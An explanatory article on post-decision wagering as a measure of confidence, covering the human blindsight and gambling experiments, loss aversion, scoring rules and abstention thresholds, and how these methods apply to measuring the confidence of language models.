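# Post-decision wagering and loss aversion in measuring the confidence of language models

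## Betting on one's own answer as a sign of confidence

Post-decision wagering is a way to measure how confident someone is in an answer without asking them. The person answers a question and then bets money or points on the answer being right, and the experimenter takes the size of the bet as a sign of confidence. Psychologists developed the method to study awareness in people, and researchers have since used similar bets and scoring rules with language models.

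In a single trial, the experimenter asks a player whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra, and the player says Canberra. This answer to the task itself is called the first-order answer. The player then places either a low bet of $1 or a high bet of $2 on that answer. Because Canberra is right, the player wins the amount bet. If the player had said Sydney, they would have lost that amount.

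The bet should reveal the player's confidence, p, which is the probability the player assigns to the answer being correct. With even payoffs like these, a player whose p is above one half can expect to earn more by betting high. By this reasoning, a player who keeps betting low must think the answers are guesses.

### Why bets instead of reports

Navindra Persaud, one of the method's inventors, explained in *Post-decision wagering* (2009) why simply asking people what they know can fail. They may be too embarrassed to say something that could be false, or may lack the words for what they know. Confidence ratings avoid some of these problems, but nothing rewards participants for reporting a faint hunch accurately, and one person's 8 out of 10 may not mean the same as another's. Betting for money gives participants an incentive and doesn't require a shared understanding of "confidence" or "awareness".

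Persaud also objected, in Scientific American's *Consciousness May Be a Sure Bet*, that a rating makes people inspect their own state of mind, so the experimenter learns whether "they're aware of their awareness" rather than whether they were aware of the decision. A bet may not avoid this problem, since the bettor also has to judge how good the answer was.

Bets had already proved useful with subjects who cannot rate their confidence reliably. Dienes and Seth (2009), in *Gambling on the unconscious*, describe earlier work in which three-year-olds spread ten tokens over possible answers and rhesus monkeys wagered tokens on their own perceptual and memory judgments. The monkeys staked more when they were more accurate.

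### The experiments of 2007

Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey brought the method to wide attention in January 2007 with their paper "Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness" in *Nature Neuroscience*. They chose three tasks that people perform well, apparently without knowing it.

The first participant was a man known as GY, who had blindsight caused by damage to his visual cortex. He could locate or detect things in the blind part of his visual field, but insisted that he saw nothing and was guessing. On each trial he judged whether a faint pattern was present, then bet either £1 or half that amount, according to Scientific American's *Put Your Money Where Your Mind Is*. He was right 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet Dobbs, Koch and Preuschoff report in *Betting on Consciousness* that he placed the high bet on only 48% of his correct answers. When he consciously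 saw the stimulus, he bet high. His reluctance to bet high in the blind field reduced his winnings. At 70% accuracy, always betting £1 would earn £40 over 100 trials, while always betting 50p would earn £20.

The second task used healthy volunteers and an artificial grammar, a hidden set of rules for stringing letters together. The volunteers memorised strings such as XMTVR, and the experimenters told them only afterwards that the strings followed rules. The volunteers then judged whether new strings followed the same rules, betting the equivalent of $2 or $4 on each judgment. They judged 81% of the strings correctly, although people in such tasks can rarely explain their choices. They bet the higher amount on 45% of their correct answers and 32% of their wrong ones.

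In the third experiment, the Iowa gambling task, players drew cards from four decks, two that made money over time and two that lost it. Before turning each card, they bet the equivalent of $20 or $40 on it. Most players came to prefer the good decks, but they usually turned over at least 30 more cards from those decks before they began to bet aggressively, Dobbs and colleagues write. In a variant, the experimenters stopped every tenth trial to question players about what they knew of the game, and this delay disappeared. *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge but not differential somatic activity*, a later study of the same task, notes that the style of questioning did not affect when players began to prefer the good decks, so it changed only when they began to bet aggressively. This is the best evidence in the original paper that asking people about their knowledge can change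 it.

Persaud, McLeod and Cowey concluded that their participants had not been aware that their decisions were correct. Someone who knows an answer is right and wants money will bet high on it, so the researchers took low bets on correct answers as evidence of knowledge without awareness.

The inference drew objections almost at once. Anil Seth argued that no behaviour can measure consciousness directly. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2024) reviews the debate and reports his narrower view that bets effectively measure metacognitive content, meaning what people think about their own decisions. Colin Clifford and colleagues showed that a simple model could reproduce GY's results even if his answers and his bets drew on exactly the same visual evidence, provided he required more of it before betting high. Persaud replied that GY would then have used the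 same evidence profitably for the answer and unprofitably for the bet, and that this is hard to explain without a lack of awareness. But there are other reasons for betting cautiously, which are easier to see when the bets are examined in detail.

### What a set of bets can show

Every trial ends in one of four ways. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, start from this grid and borrow its labels from the study of signal detection, so that a high bet on a correct answer counts as a hit and a high bet on a wrong answer as a false alarm. The percentages from the grammar task, worked out for 100 answers and rounded, give the following counts:

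| | High bet | Low bet |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | 36 (hit) | 45 (miss) |
| **Wrong answer** | 6 (false alarm) | 13 (correct rejection) |

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well the bets separate correct answers from wrong ones. In this experiment they did so weakly, with volunteers betting high on 45% of their correct answers and 32% of their wrong ones. About 86% of high-bet answers were correct, compared with about 78% of low-bet answers. The volunteers therefore had some idea of when they were right, but they were also well above chance when they bet low. Dienes and Seth draw both conclusions from the experiment, so the result is less stark than "performance without awareness" suggests.

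The wagering criterion is the level of evidence a person requires before betting high. If the volunteers had required more evidence, they might have bet high on only 25% of their correct answers and 15% of their wrong ones. Both rates would have fallen, but this would not show that the volunteers had become worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. If a person bets low every time, the bets carry no information about sensitivity. The volunteers' actual criterion was strict for the payoffs on offer. With stakes of one and two units, the bets in the table earn 92 units, while betting high every time would have earned 124.

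GY's 48% is a hit rate, and a low hit rate can result from either poor sensitivity or a strict criterion. In 2011, Persaud and colleagues weakened the stimuli in GY's normal field until he was equally accurate on both sides. He was just as willing to bet money on the blind side, but his high bets there followed his accuracy less closely. Timidity does not easily explain this difference in sensitivity.

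Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) gives the example of someone who reports 75% confidence over many trials and is well calibrated if 75% of those answers are right. Confidence can be sensitive, meaning that it distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones, without being well calibrated. For example, a forecaster who says 99% for every correct answer and 98% for every wrong one separates the two perfectly but is badly overconfident about the wrong ones.

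The table cannot show calibration, because a high bet is not a probability. To convert it into one, an experimenter must know how confident the bettor has to be before choosing the high bet, which depends partly on how averse the bettor is to losing.

### Loss aversion

Suppose a friend offers you a bet on a coin toss in which you lose $10 on tails. The bet favours you on average if heads pays more than $10, but many people would turn down $11 because the prospect of losing $10 affects them more than the prospect of winning it. Someone who will play only if heads pays at least $20 counts each lost dollar as heavily as two won dollars. This factor is the person's loss aversion, written s, and here s = 2. A value of s = 1 means no loss aversion.

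The same attitude affects bets on one's own answers. A player who is 60% sure and has s = 1 should bet high, while a player who is equally sure but has s = 2 will prefer to bet low. An experimenter who sees only the two bets would conclude that the second player was less confident, or less aware. Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, found that loss aversion changes people's bets while what they can see stays the same.

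In *A Mechanism Design Approach to Measure Awareness*, Ferraioli, Ventre and Aranyi (2015) prove that, in their model, post-decision wagering reveals awareness if and only if the bettor is rational, is risk-neutral and has no prior expectation about which answer will come up next. Few people meet all of these conditions. Bets can still be informative, but inferring confidence from a stake requires either a separate estimate of the bettor's attitude to loss or a bet designed so that this attitude doesn't affect the result.

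### What changes with a language model

The human experiments used bets to test awareness, such as whether GY knew that he knew. Researchers can use the same procedure with language models to answer a simpler question, whether the stake rises and falls with the probability that the answer is correct. They can do this without taking a position on consciousness, by checking the bets against the answers and against other measures of confidence. Below, "confidence" means that probability and implies nothing about experience. "Loss aversion" in a model likewise means only a pattern of betting as if losses counted for more than equal gains.

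Researchers can use more of those other measures with models than with people. The most obvious is verbal confidence, a probability or rating that the model gives when asked. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used a prompt in which the model sees a question and its own earlier answer, then picks one of ten classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%).

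Token-probability confidence is based on the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next token, rather than on a self-report. Researchers can calculate it when the developer gives access to those probabilities. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) does this for multiple-choice questions. It scores each option by the average log-probability of its tokens, so that long options are not penalized for their length, and then rescales the scores to sum to one across the options. The confidence is the highest-scoring option's share. For open questions, Steyvers and Peters describe a variant in which the model first answers and is then asked separately whether that answer is true. The confidence is the probability it assigns to "true" as against "false".

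The measures do not always agree. Steyvers and Peters report that token probabilities tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better than verbal ratings do, but can still be poorly calibrated. In their example, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, gave a randomly chosen correct answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 78% of the time, yet its confidence exceeded its accuracy. A token probability can therefore serve as a check on a bet, but it can also be inaccurate.

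A researcher testing a model can also save the first-order answer, then ask for a bet in one copy of the conversation and for a rating in another, so that neither request can influence the other. This was not possible with the Iowa players, who could not forget the experimenters' questions.

The stakes are hard to compare with those people face, because in most model studies the points exist only as text. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), for example, tells models in the prompt that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 1, 3 or 4 points, depending on the version. Declining to answer (abstention) works here like a stake of zero, and with a penalty of 3 points, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75%. But no account receives the points, and even a running balance in the prompt is only text. A heavy loss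 does not change the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine its output.

In training, by contrast, a penalty for a confident mistake changes what the model does afterwards, because a program scores the model's outputs and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Steyvers and Peters cite work that trained models with rewards for conveying their uncertainty accurately to a listener. After this training, the models' verbal confidence was a better indicator of whether their answers were right.

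The stakes in human experiments are not always fully real either. Persaud describes the winnings and penalties in the Iowa task as pretend cash, and Dienes and Seth had students bet sweets but waived any debt left at the end. Those students, though, had a lifetime's experience of winning and losing things they wanted. A model responds to a prompt about points on the basis of its training, which includes a great deal of human writing about money, risk and exams. If it bets less after reading that mistakes carry a large penalty, the bet alone does not show whether it is working out the expected score or reproducing the caution that people show in such situations.

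## How payoffs and loss aversion decide the stake

To judge whether a bet is cautious, we need to know which bet the payoffs favour. This is easiest to work out for a risk-neutral bettor, who cares only about the average number of points won. When choosing between two bets, or between answering and abstaining, a risk-neutral bettor compares p with a cut-off that depends only on the payoffs. Loss aversion moves the cut-off, sometimes a long way, without changing p.

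### High or low at even odds

A bettor who stakes x at even odds wins x with probability p and loses x with probability 1 − p. The expected gain is

px − (1 − p)x = (2p − 1)x

When p is above one half, each extra unit staked adds to the expected gain, so the high bet is better. When p is below one half, the low bet is better because it loses less on average. The distance of p from one half doesn't affect the choice. A player who is 51% sure that the capital is Canberra expects to win 4 cents from the $2 bet and 2 cents from the $1 bet. At 99%, the figures are $1.96 and 98 cents. Both players should bet high, so the experimenter cannot tell from their bets which one is more confident.

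When a question has two options, anyone who picks the likelier one is at least 50% sure of it, so betting high on every trial never lowers the expected winnings. Clifford and his colleagues objected that a player could therefore maximise earnings with a strategy that has nothing to do with awareness. Ferraioli and colleagues reply that a player who bets low only on pure guesses earns just as much, because both bets have an expected gain of zero at exactly 50%. That is correct, but the payoffs give a player who is guessing no reason to prefer the low bet, so the method relies on how players break the tie.

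### Answering under a penalty

The same calculation works for tests in which a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and abstaining earns 0. The expected score from answering is

p − k(1 − p) = (1 + k)p − k

The expected score from answering is positive when p exceeds the answer threshold τ = k/(1 + k). Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive the same threshold in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* and use penalties from 0.1 to 100, which give values of τ from 9% to 99%. With k = 0, as in the usual accuracy score, τ is zero and wrong guesses carry no penalty.

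To set a particular threshold τ, a tester solves the formula for the penalty, k = τ/(1 − τ). A threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9. This conversion is easy to get wrong. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* notes that the preprint proposing one such prompt gave a penalty of 2, instead of 3, for a threshold of 75%. A penalty of 2 justifies answering from 67% confidence upwards, so a model that maximized its expected points would have answered below the stated threshold.

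The calculation is much older than language models. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) shows that rescaling these scores gives a rule that Chow published in 1970, which assigns a loss of 1 to an error and 1 − τ to abstaining. With two options and known probabilities, abstaining can be the better choice only if its loss is less than one half, because the more likely option always has at least a 50% chance of being correct. Examiners have long used a related calculation. On a five-option question with a quarter-point penalty, τ is 20%, the same as the chance that a blind guess is correct. *To Guess or Not to Guess*, an analysis of exams scored this way, notes that a student who wants the highest expected score never gains by leaving a blank, even though the instructions typically discourage guessing.

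A threshold can influence a decision only if the bettor knows the payoffs. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests systems that retrieve documents before answering, with k set at 4 and τ at 80%, but does not tell them how they are scored. The paper can therefore use the threshold to judge how often commercial products decline to answer by default, but not to show whether they would respond to a penalty.

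Even a bettor who knows the payoffs has little reason to be careful near the threshold. Wang and colleagues calculate that the wrong choice lowers the expected score by (1 + k) times the distance between p and τ. With k = 3, a bettor who abstains gives up an average of 0.2 points when 80% sure, but only 0.04 when 76% sure. Choices far from the threshold are therefore better evidence about how a bettor decides.

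### Why a free choice of stake goes to extremes

Letting a risk-neutral player choose any stake tells the experimenter no more about the player's confidence than offering only the lowest and highest stakes. Suppose a player has 100 points and may stake any number of them at even odds. The expected gain from staking x points is (2p − 1)x, where p is the player's probability of being right. This is a straight line in x, so the best stake lies at one end of the range. A player who is 60% sure expects to gain 4 points by staking 20 and 20 points by staking all 100. Below 50%, the best stake is zero.

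Intermediate stakes make sense for someone to whom each further point lost matters more than the one before. Economists often describe such a person with logarithmic utility, in which doubling one's wealth is always worth the same amount, however rich one is. If the player stakes a fraction f of the total, the expected utility is

p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Raising f slightly increases expected utility at a rate of p/(1 + f) through the possible win and reduces it at a rate of (1 − p)/(1 − f) through the possible loss. The two balance when f = 2p − 1, so the player stakes 20% of the points when 60% sure, 50% when 75% sure and 80% when 90% sure. Gamblers call this rule the Kelly criterion. An experimenter who knew that the player had logarithmic utility could calculate p from any positive stake as (1 + f)/2.

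The same stake implies a different level of confidence under a different utility curve. If utility is the square root of wealth, a milder curve than the logarithm, the best fraction to stake is (2p − 1)/(p² + (1 − p)²), so a player who is 75% sure stakes 80%. An experimenter who sees an 80% stake should therefore infer 90% confidence if the player's utility is logarithmic, but 75% if it is the square root. The stake varies with confidence in both cases, but the experimenter can't convert it into a probability without knowing the curve.

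### Putting the curve into the payment

The experimenter can avoid relying on the bettor's curve by building one into the payment. The best-known way is the quadratic rule, also called the Brier rule. The bettor reports a confidence c and receives 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right and 1 − c² if it is wrong. The expected score works out as

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when c = p. A risk-neutral bettor who is 70% sure expects 0.79 from reporting 70% and 0.70 from reporting 100%. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper when only the honest report maximizes the expected payoff, as it does here.

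Squaring the error is essential. If the payment were c for a right answer and 1 − c for a wrong one, the same bettor would expect 0.58 from reporting 70% and 0.70 from reporting 100%, and so would exaggerate. This rule is equivalent to the free stake.

The quadratic rule can also be understood as a series of bets. At a threshold τ, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores a correct answer 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0, so an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − τ. The series offers one such bet at every threshold from 0 to 100%, and a report of c accepts all the bets below c. A bettor who is 70% sure wants every bet up to 70% and none above it. The accepted bets, added up and doubled, give 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. This differs from the quadratic score only by one point for every wrong answer, which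 doesn't depend on c. Proper scoring rules in general are mixtures of threshold scores, as *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* mentions, so they test confidence across the whole scale rather than at the one point a single penalty tests.

The logarithmic bettor also follows a proper scoring rule. Staking a fraction 2c − 1 of the wealth at even odds leaves 2c times the original amount after a right answer and 2(1 − c) times after a wrong one. Apart from a constant, the logarithms of these amounts are ln c and ln(1 − c), which is the logarithmic scoring rule. The curvature can come from either the bettor's utility or the payment, but if both are linear, the bettor gains nothing by choosing an intermediate stake.

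Ferraioli and colleagues give an example that looks more like a wager. For reports x of one half or more, the player wins 1.5x² − x³ if right and loses x³ if wrong. A player who reports 60% risks 0.216 to win 0.324, while one who reports 90% risks 0.729 to win 0.486. Raising the report from 60% to 90% more than triples the possible loss but increases the prize by only half. A player who is 60% sure gains 0.108 on average by reporting honestly and nothing by claiming 90%.

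If a model reports its confidence, the decision whether to answer can also wait until the model is in use. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) compares two policies in a mathematical model of training. One learns to choose whether to answer under a penalty. The other always answers during training and reports a confidence c, scored by the quadratic rule. In use, it abstains only when c falls below the threshold. Both aim to answer the same questions, but only the second produces a number that can be compared with a different threshold. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends reporting both a score from a proper rule for the confidence that a model expresses in the answers it gives and a separate score that allows for abstention.

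Proper rules have the practical weakness that they barely penalize a careless report, even though the honest report scores best. Because the error is squared, the penalty for a report that is off by ten percentage points is only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Adding loss aversion

A loss-averse bettor counts each point lost as s points. At even odds, a stake of x is worth px − s(1 − p)x, and the high bet is better only if p exceeds s/(1 + s). Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put s at about 2.25, which raises the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.69. Ferraioli and colleagues obtain the same cut-off, and also consider a bettor with s below 1, who enjoys the gamble and bets high even on a pure guess.

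Loss aversion alone does not produce graded stakes. It gives gains and losses different slopes, but both are still straight lines, so the value of the bet is still linear in x. A player who can choose any stake therefore still bets everything or nothing, and s only changes the confidence at which the player switches between the two.

Under an error penalty, the loss-averse bettor treats k as if it were sk, and the threshold becomes sk/(1 + sk). With k = 3 it rises from 0.75 to 0.86 when s = 2. The shift depends heavily on the penalty:

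| Penalty k | Threshold when s = 1 | Threshold when s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.995 |

At a penalty of 100, even a neutral bettor should abstain unless almost certain, so loss aversion can make little difference. A test with a penalty near 1 is much more likely to detect it, provided that enough answers have confidence between the neutral and loss-averse thresholds.

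Abstentions are as ambiguous as low bets. A model that abstains under k = 3 may be 80% confident and behave as if s = 2, or it may be 70% confident and neutral.

Loss aversion also distorts reports under proper rules if the bettor experiences the payments as gains and losses. In the list of small bets behind the quadratic rule, a bettor with confidence p and loss-aversion factor s accepts offers only up to p/(p + s(1 − p)), so someone who is 80% sure and has s = 2 reports 67%. When s is known, Ferraioli and colleagues can correct for it by multiplying every prize by s and leaving losses unchanged. They prove that when s is unknown, no fixed schedule of payments can strictly reward honest reports from everyone.

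The reason is clearest with only two possible reports, "guessing" and "sure". Choosing "sure" instead of "guessing" adds G to the payment for a right answer and subtracts L from the payment for a wrong one. A bettor who weighs losses s times as heavily as gains chooses "sure" when p, its probability of being right, exceeds sL/(G + sL). For any G and L, this cut-off rises towards 100% as s grows, so at any confidence short of certainty, a sufficiently loss-averse bettor will report "guessing". The proof covers payments in fixed amounts of money or points, and an experimenter can avoid the problem by paying in chances of winning a single prize.

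### When the size of the stake matters

In the formulas so far, a person who dislikes losing does not become more cautious as the stake grows. The cut-off s/(1 + s) does not depend on the stake, because a larger high bet increases the possible gain and the possible loss in the same proportion.

For the size to matter, gains and losses have to curve differently. In the model that Fleming and Dolan used, a gain of x is worth x^a and a loss of x costs s times x^b, where a and b are both below 1. This builds in diminishing sensitivity, meaning that the step from £1 to £2 feels larger than the step from £9 to £10. A bettor choosing between a low stake L and a high stake H bets high when the odds of being right, p/(1 − p), exceed

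s × (H^b − L^b) / (H^a − L^a)

If a and b are equal, the fraction is 1 whatever the stakes, and the cut-off is again s/(1 + s). Fleming and Dolan therefore required b to be larger than a, so that as the stake rises, the value of gains grows more slowly than the pain of losses. For example, with a = 0.7 and b = 0.9, raising a stake from £1 to £10 makes the gain feel about 5 times as large and the loss about 8 times as large.

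Their participants had a low bet of 50p and a high bet of £1, £2, £5 or £10. The table gives the confidence needed for the high bet at each size, using those exponents as an illustration:

| High stake | Equal curvature, s = 2.25 | a = 0.7, b = 0.9, s = 2.25 | a = 0.7, b = 0.9, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| £2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| £5 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| £10 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

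The bettor in the column for equal curvature is strongly loss-averse but bets the same way whatever the size of the stake. If a study raises the stakes and finds no change in betting, its subjects, human or artificial, may therefore still be loss-averse. The study could also miss a real effect of the stakes. Even in the column where the cut-off rises from 0.73 to 0.79, only answers with confidence between those values change from a high bet to a low one, and a set of questions may produce few such answers.

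It is just as easy to infer loss aversion where there is none. With s = 1, the bettor has no loss-aversion factor but still becomes more cautious as the stake grows, because the two curves differ. A stake-size effect is evidence of that difference, and testing whether s also plays a role requires comparing models with and without it. Fleming and Dolan made this comparison and found that s improved the fit to their participants' data.

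Different curves for gains and losses also make the stake vary with confidence again. If free to choose any stake at even odds, the bettor with a = 0.7, b = 0.9 and s = 2.25 would stake about 0.3 units when 70% sure, 5 units when 80% sure and nearly 300 when 90% sure. The stake rises so steeply that small errors in the exponents would make any estimate of p from it unreliable.

Fleming and Dolan's model also links the cut-off on confidence to the wagering criterion. The criterion applies only to the evidence in the current trial, while confidence also depends on how often the person is right in general. In the example above, a £1 bet requires odds of 2.7 to 1. Someone who gets 79% of such judgments right starts with odds of almost 3.8 to 1, and can bet high even if the evidence on this trial is slightly more typical of a wrong answer. Someone who gets 60% right starts at 1.5 to 1, and needs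 evidence that is 1.8 times as likely after a right answer as after a wrong one. A harder task therefore makes the criterion stricter even when the cut-off on p stays the same.

### Equivalent scores, different losses

A tester can set the same threshold without mentioning a penalty. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns τ, then answering has an expected score of p, which is better than abstaining when p exceeds τ. With τ = 0.75, the scores are 1, 0 and 0.75, compared with 1, −3 and 0 in the penalty version. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* converts the penalty scores by multiplying each by 1 − τ and adding τ. This doesn't change which choice has the higher expected score, so the two versions are the same decision for a neutral bettor.

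A loss-averse bettor who counts gains and losses from zero treats the two versions differently. In the gain-only version, the worst result is 0, so nothing counts as a loss and the threshold stays at 0.75 whatever the value of s. In the penalty version, the threshold is 0.86 when s = 2. At 80% confidence, this bettor therefore answers in the gain-only version but abstains in the penalty version.

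The effect of loss aversion here depends on the score from which the bettor counts gains and losses. Someone who regards the 0.75 points for abstaining as already theirs sees a right answer as a gain of 0.25 and a wrong one as a loss of 0.75. The loss is three times the gain, as in the penalty version, so the threshold is again 0.86. The scores in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* already have the 0.75 subtracted, so loss aversion affects a bettor who counts from zero in the same way.

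Instructions can also turn every result into a loss. A player might start with full marks and lose nothing for a right answer, 1 point for abstaining and 4 points for a wrong answer. Since s now multiplies both sides of the comparison, it cancels. Curvature does not cancel, and it pushes the threshold in opposite directions in the two versions without mixed gains and losses:

| Scores for right, wrong, abstain | Neutral | s = 2, no curvature | s = 2.25, a = 0.7, b = 0.9 |
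|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −3, 0 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 1, 0, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 0, −4, −1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

In the gain-only version, the curved bettor prefers a certain 0.75 to a gamble on 1, which is ordinary risk aversion. In the full-marks version, the same bettor would rather risk losing 4 than accept a certain loss of 1. Removing the penalties therefore removes the effect of s for someone who counts gains and losses from zero, but their threshold may still differ from the neutral one.

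Research on exams supports this. *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* shows that penalties for errors and rewards for omissions, which test designers had treated as interchangeable, are equivalent only for risk-neutral students, and it attributes the differences in a field experiment to risk aversion. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* describes three experiments in which people stated how certain they would need to be before answering in a hypothetical test. The results agreed with the prediction that framing matters.

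A gain-only payment may still involve losses. In the impossibility proof of Ferraioli and colleagues, the smaller of two possible payments always counts as the loss, even if both are positive. A bettor who sees payments this way would be just as cautious under 1, 0 and 0.75 as under a penalty, because a wrong answer still pays less than a right one. Comparing the two versions is one way to test whether the proof applies to a particular bettor.

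For a language model, the comparison needs carefully matched prompts. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* used both versions at τ = 0.75, one with a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer and the other with 0.75 points for "I don't know". Both prompts also stated the 75% threshold in words. A model could follow that instruction and ignore the points, and its answers would then look neutral however heavily it would otherwise weigh losses.

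## How loss aversion distorts human wagers

The formulas show that people may bet cautiously on answers they believe are right. In 2008, two groups of researchers argued that this caution might explain the low bets that Persaud, McLeod and Cowey had taken as evidence that people lacked awareness.

Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher considered a player who is only guessing, for whom both bets have an expected gain of zero. According to Persaud's summary, they suggested that guessers bet low because they are loss-averse. If so, the method depends on loss aversion. But a player who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (s = 2) bets low until they are 67% sure, so a low bet doesn't necessarily mean they are guessing. Schurger and Sher proposed replacing the low bet with a bet on a random event, such as a coin flip.

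The other group, Clifford, Arabzadeh and Harris, relied on their model of GY, in which the answers and the bets draw on the same evidence. A simplified calculation with GY's accuracy shows that a player in such a model needs little caution to reproduce his bets. Suppose the evidence on each trial is a number from a bell curve, centred above zero when the pattern is present and equally far below zero when it is absent. The player answers "present" whenever the number is positive, and the answer is more likely to be right the further the number is from zero. The player is right 70% of the time if the two centres are about 1.05 standard deviations apart. A player who bets high only when at least 73% sure will then bet high on 48% of correct answers, which was GY's figure, and on about 24% of wrong ones. At even odds, 73% is the cut-off for someone with s = 2.7, which is not far above Tversky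 and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25.

Persaud replies that GY would then have used the evidence unprofitably when betting. This reply has less force against loss-averse bettors, who give up expected winnings to avoid losses and may know that the answer is probably right. Persaud accepts that people value money differently and suggests comparing conditions within the same person. The 2011 comparison of GY's normal and blind fields did this, and his dislike of losing was presumably the same for both.

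### Raising the stake without changing the stimulus

Fleming and Dolan tested the effect of money directly by varying the stakes and the visibility of the stimuli independently. Thirteen people each completed more than a thousand trials over two days. On each trial, four letters appeared briefly in one of four places before a mask covered them, and the participant judged whether they formed a word. The non-words were pronounceable strings that differed from real words by a vowel. Fleming and Dolan found the display time at which each person was right 79% of the time, then showed the letters for 100%, 80% or 50% of that time.

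After each judgment, the participant chose between the 50p bet and a high bet, which was fixed at £1, £2, £5 or £10 for each block of trials. To make £10 stakes affordable, the experimenters told participants that only one randomly chosen trial from each block would count. Because any trial could be chosen, participants had reason to treat each bet as real.

As the high stake rose, people placed it on a smaller share of their correct answers. This happened even with the longest displays, and the effect did not detectably depend on display time. Their ability to tell words from non-words stayed the same. An experimenter who measured awareness by high bets on correct answers would have concluded that people were less aware of the same letters when they could lose £10 than when they could lose £1.

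Fleming and Dolan then fitted two versions of their utility model to the bets. Both allowed the utility function to curve differently for gains and losses, but only one included s. That version fitted better by 73.2 points on the Bayesian information criterion, which measures how closely a model fits, with a penalty for extra parameters. On the scale they used, a difference of 3 counts as strong evidence. The fitted values of s averaged 2.74 and ranged from 1.94 to 4.53.

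The participants may not have disliked losses by exactly these amounts. In the model, a larger s makes people require more evidence for a high bet at every stake, so the estimates of s would also reflect any general reluctance to bet high. Fleming and Dolan did not measure loss aversion separately, for example with coin-toss gambles, although their estimates are in line with earlier ones.

If the estimates are roughly right, the differences between people are a serious problem for the method. Under the simple even-odds formula, the lowest and highest values of s give cut-offs of 66% and 82%, so two participants who were both 75% sure on every trial could bet differently each time. Fleming and Dolan point out that the problem may be worse when researchers compare patients with healthy volunteers, because an illness or injury could change a person's attitude to losses as well as their awareness.

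### Separating caution from sensitivity

To find out whether a larger stake changes people's criterion, their sensitivity or both, researchers use the hit rate H (high bets on correct answers) and the false-alarm rate F (high bets on wrong ones). They convert each rate to a z-score, which is the point on a standard bell curve below which that share of the curve lies. A rate of 50% has a z-score of 0 and a rate of 80% has a z-score of 0.84. The two measures are then

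sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose someone bets high on 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. The z-scores are 0.84 and −0.25, so sensitivity is 1.09 and the criterion is −0.29. After the experimenter raises the stake, the same person bets high on 60% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The z-scores are now 0.25 and −0.84. Sensitivity is still 1.09, but the criterion has risen to 0.29.

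The last two rows of the table assume that the person answers 80% of the questions correctly in both cases.

| | Lower stake | Higher stake |
|---|---|---|
| High bets on correct answers | 80% | 60% |
| High bets on wrong answers | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Criterion | −0.29 | 0.29 |
| Accuracy when betting high | 89% | 92% |
| Accuracy when betting low | 57% | 67% |

Researchers often treat a low bet as a guess, so if people are right more often than chance when they bet low, the researchers conclude that they have unconscious knowledge. In the last row, accuracy on low bets rises from 57% to 67% only because the person has become more cautious and now bets low on answers that used to get high bets. A strict criterion can therefore make knowledge look less conscious than it is.

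In Fleming and Dolan's experiment, raising the stake made the criterion stricter, as their model predicted. The criterion also became stricter when the letters were harder to see. Fleming and Dolan compare this with Philip Higham's work on a scholastic aptitude test that let people leave questions blank. People scored lower when the penalty for wrong answers was larger, because they required more confidence before answering.

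The criterion depended on the participant's answer as well as on the money. Participants were much more willing to bet high after answering "word" (average criterion −0.16) than after answering "non-word" (0.60). They may have found it easier to be sure of having seen a word than of not having seen one. This gap was about the same at every stake, so it doesn't explain the effect of the money, but it is another reason why a low bet may not mean what an experimenter expects.

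### When sensitivity falls as well

For the shortest displays, sensitivity fell from 0.91 in the £1 blocks to 0.50 in the £10 blocks, although Fleming and Dolan's model predicted that larger stakes would leave it almost unchanged. A person with a criterion of zero would bet high on 68% of correct answers and 32% of wrong ones at a sensitivity of 0.91, but on 60% and 40% at 0.50.

They considered whether the change in criterion could have artificially produced this fall in sensitivity. The z-score formula assumes that the evidence behind correct and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, which is not quite true in their model. But the resulting error should have made sensitivity rise slightly at higher stakes, so it cannot explain the fall.

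Their other check is less convincing. They counted low bets on correct answers and high bets on wrong ones as mismatches, and found that these rose from 34% of bets at £1 to 45% at £10. Caution alone can cause such an increase. In the table above, mismatches rise from 24% to 36% although sensitivity stays the same.

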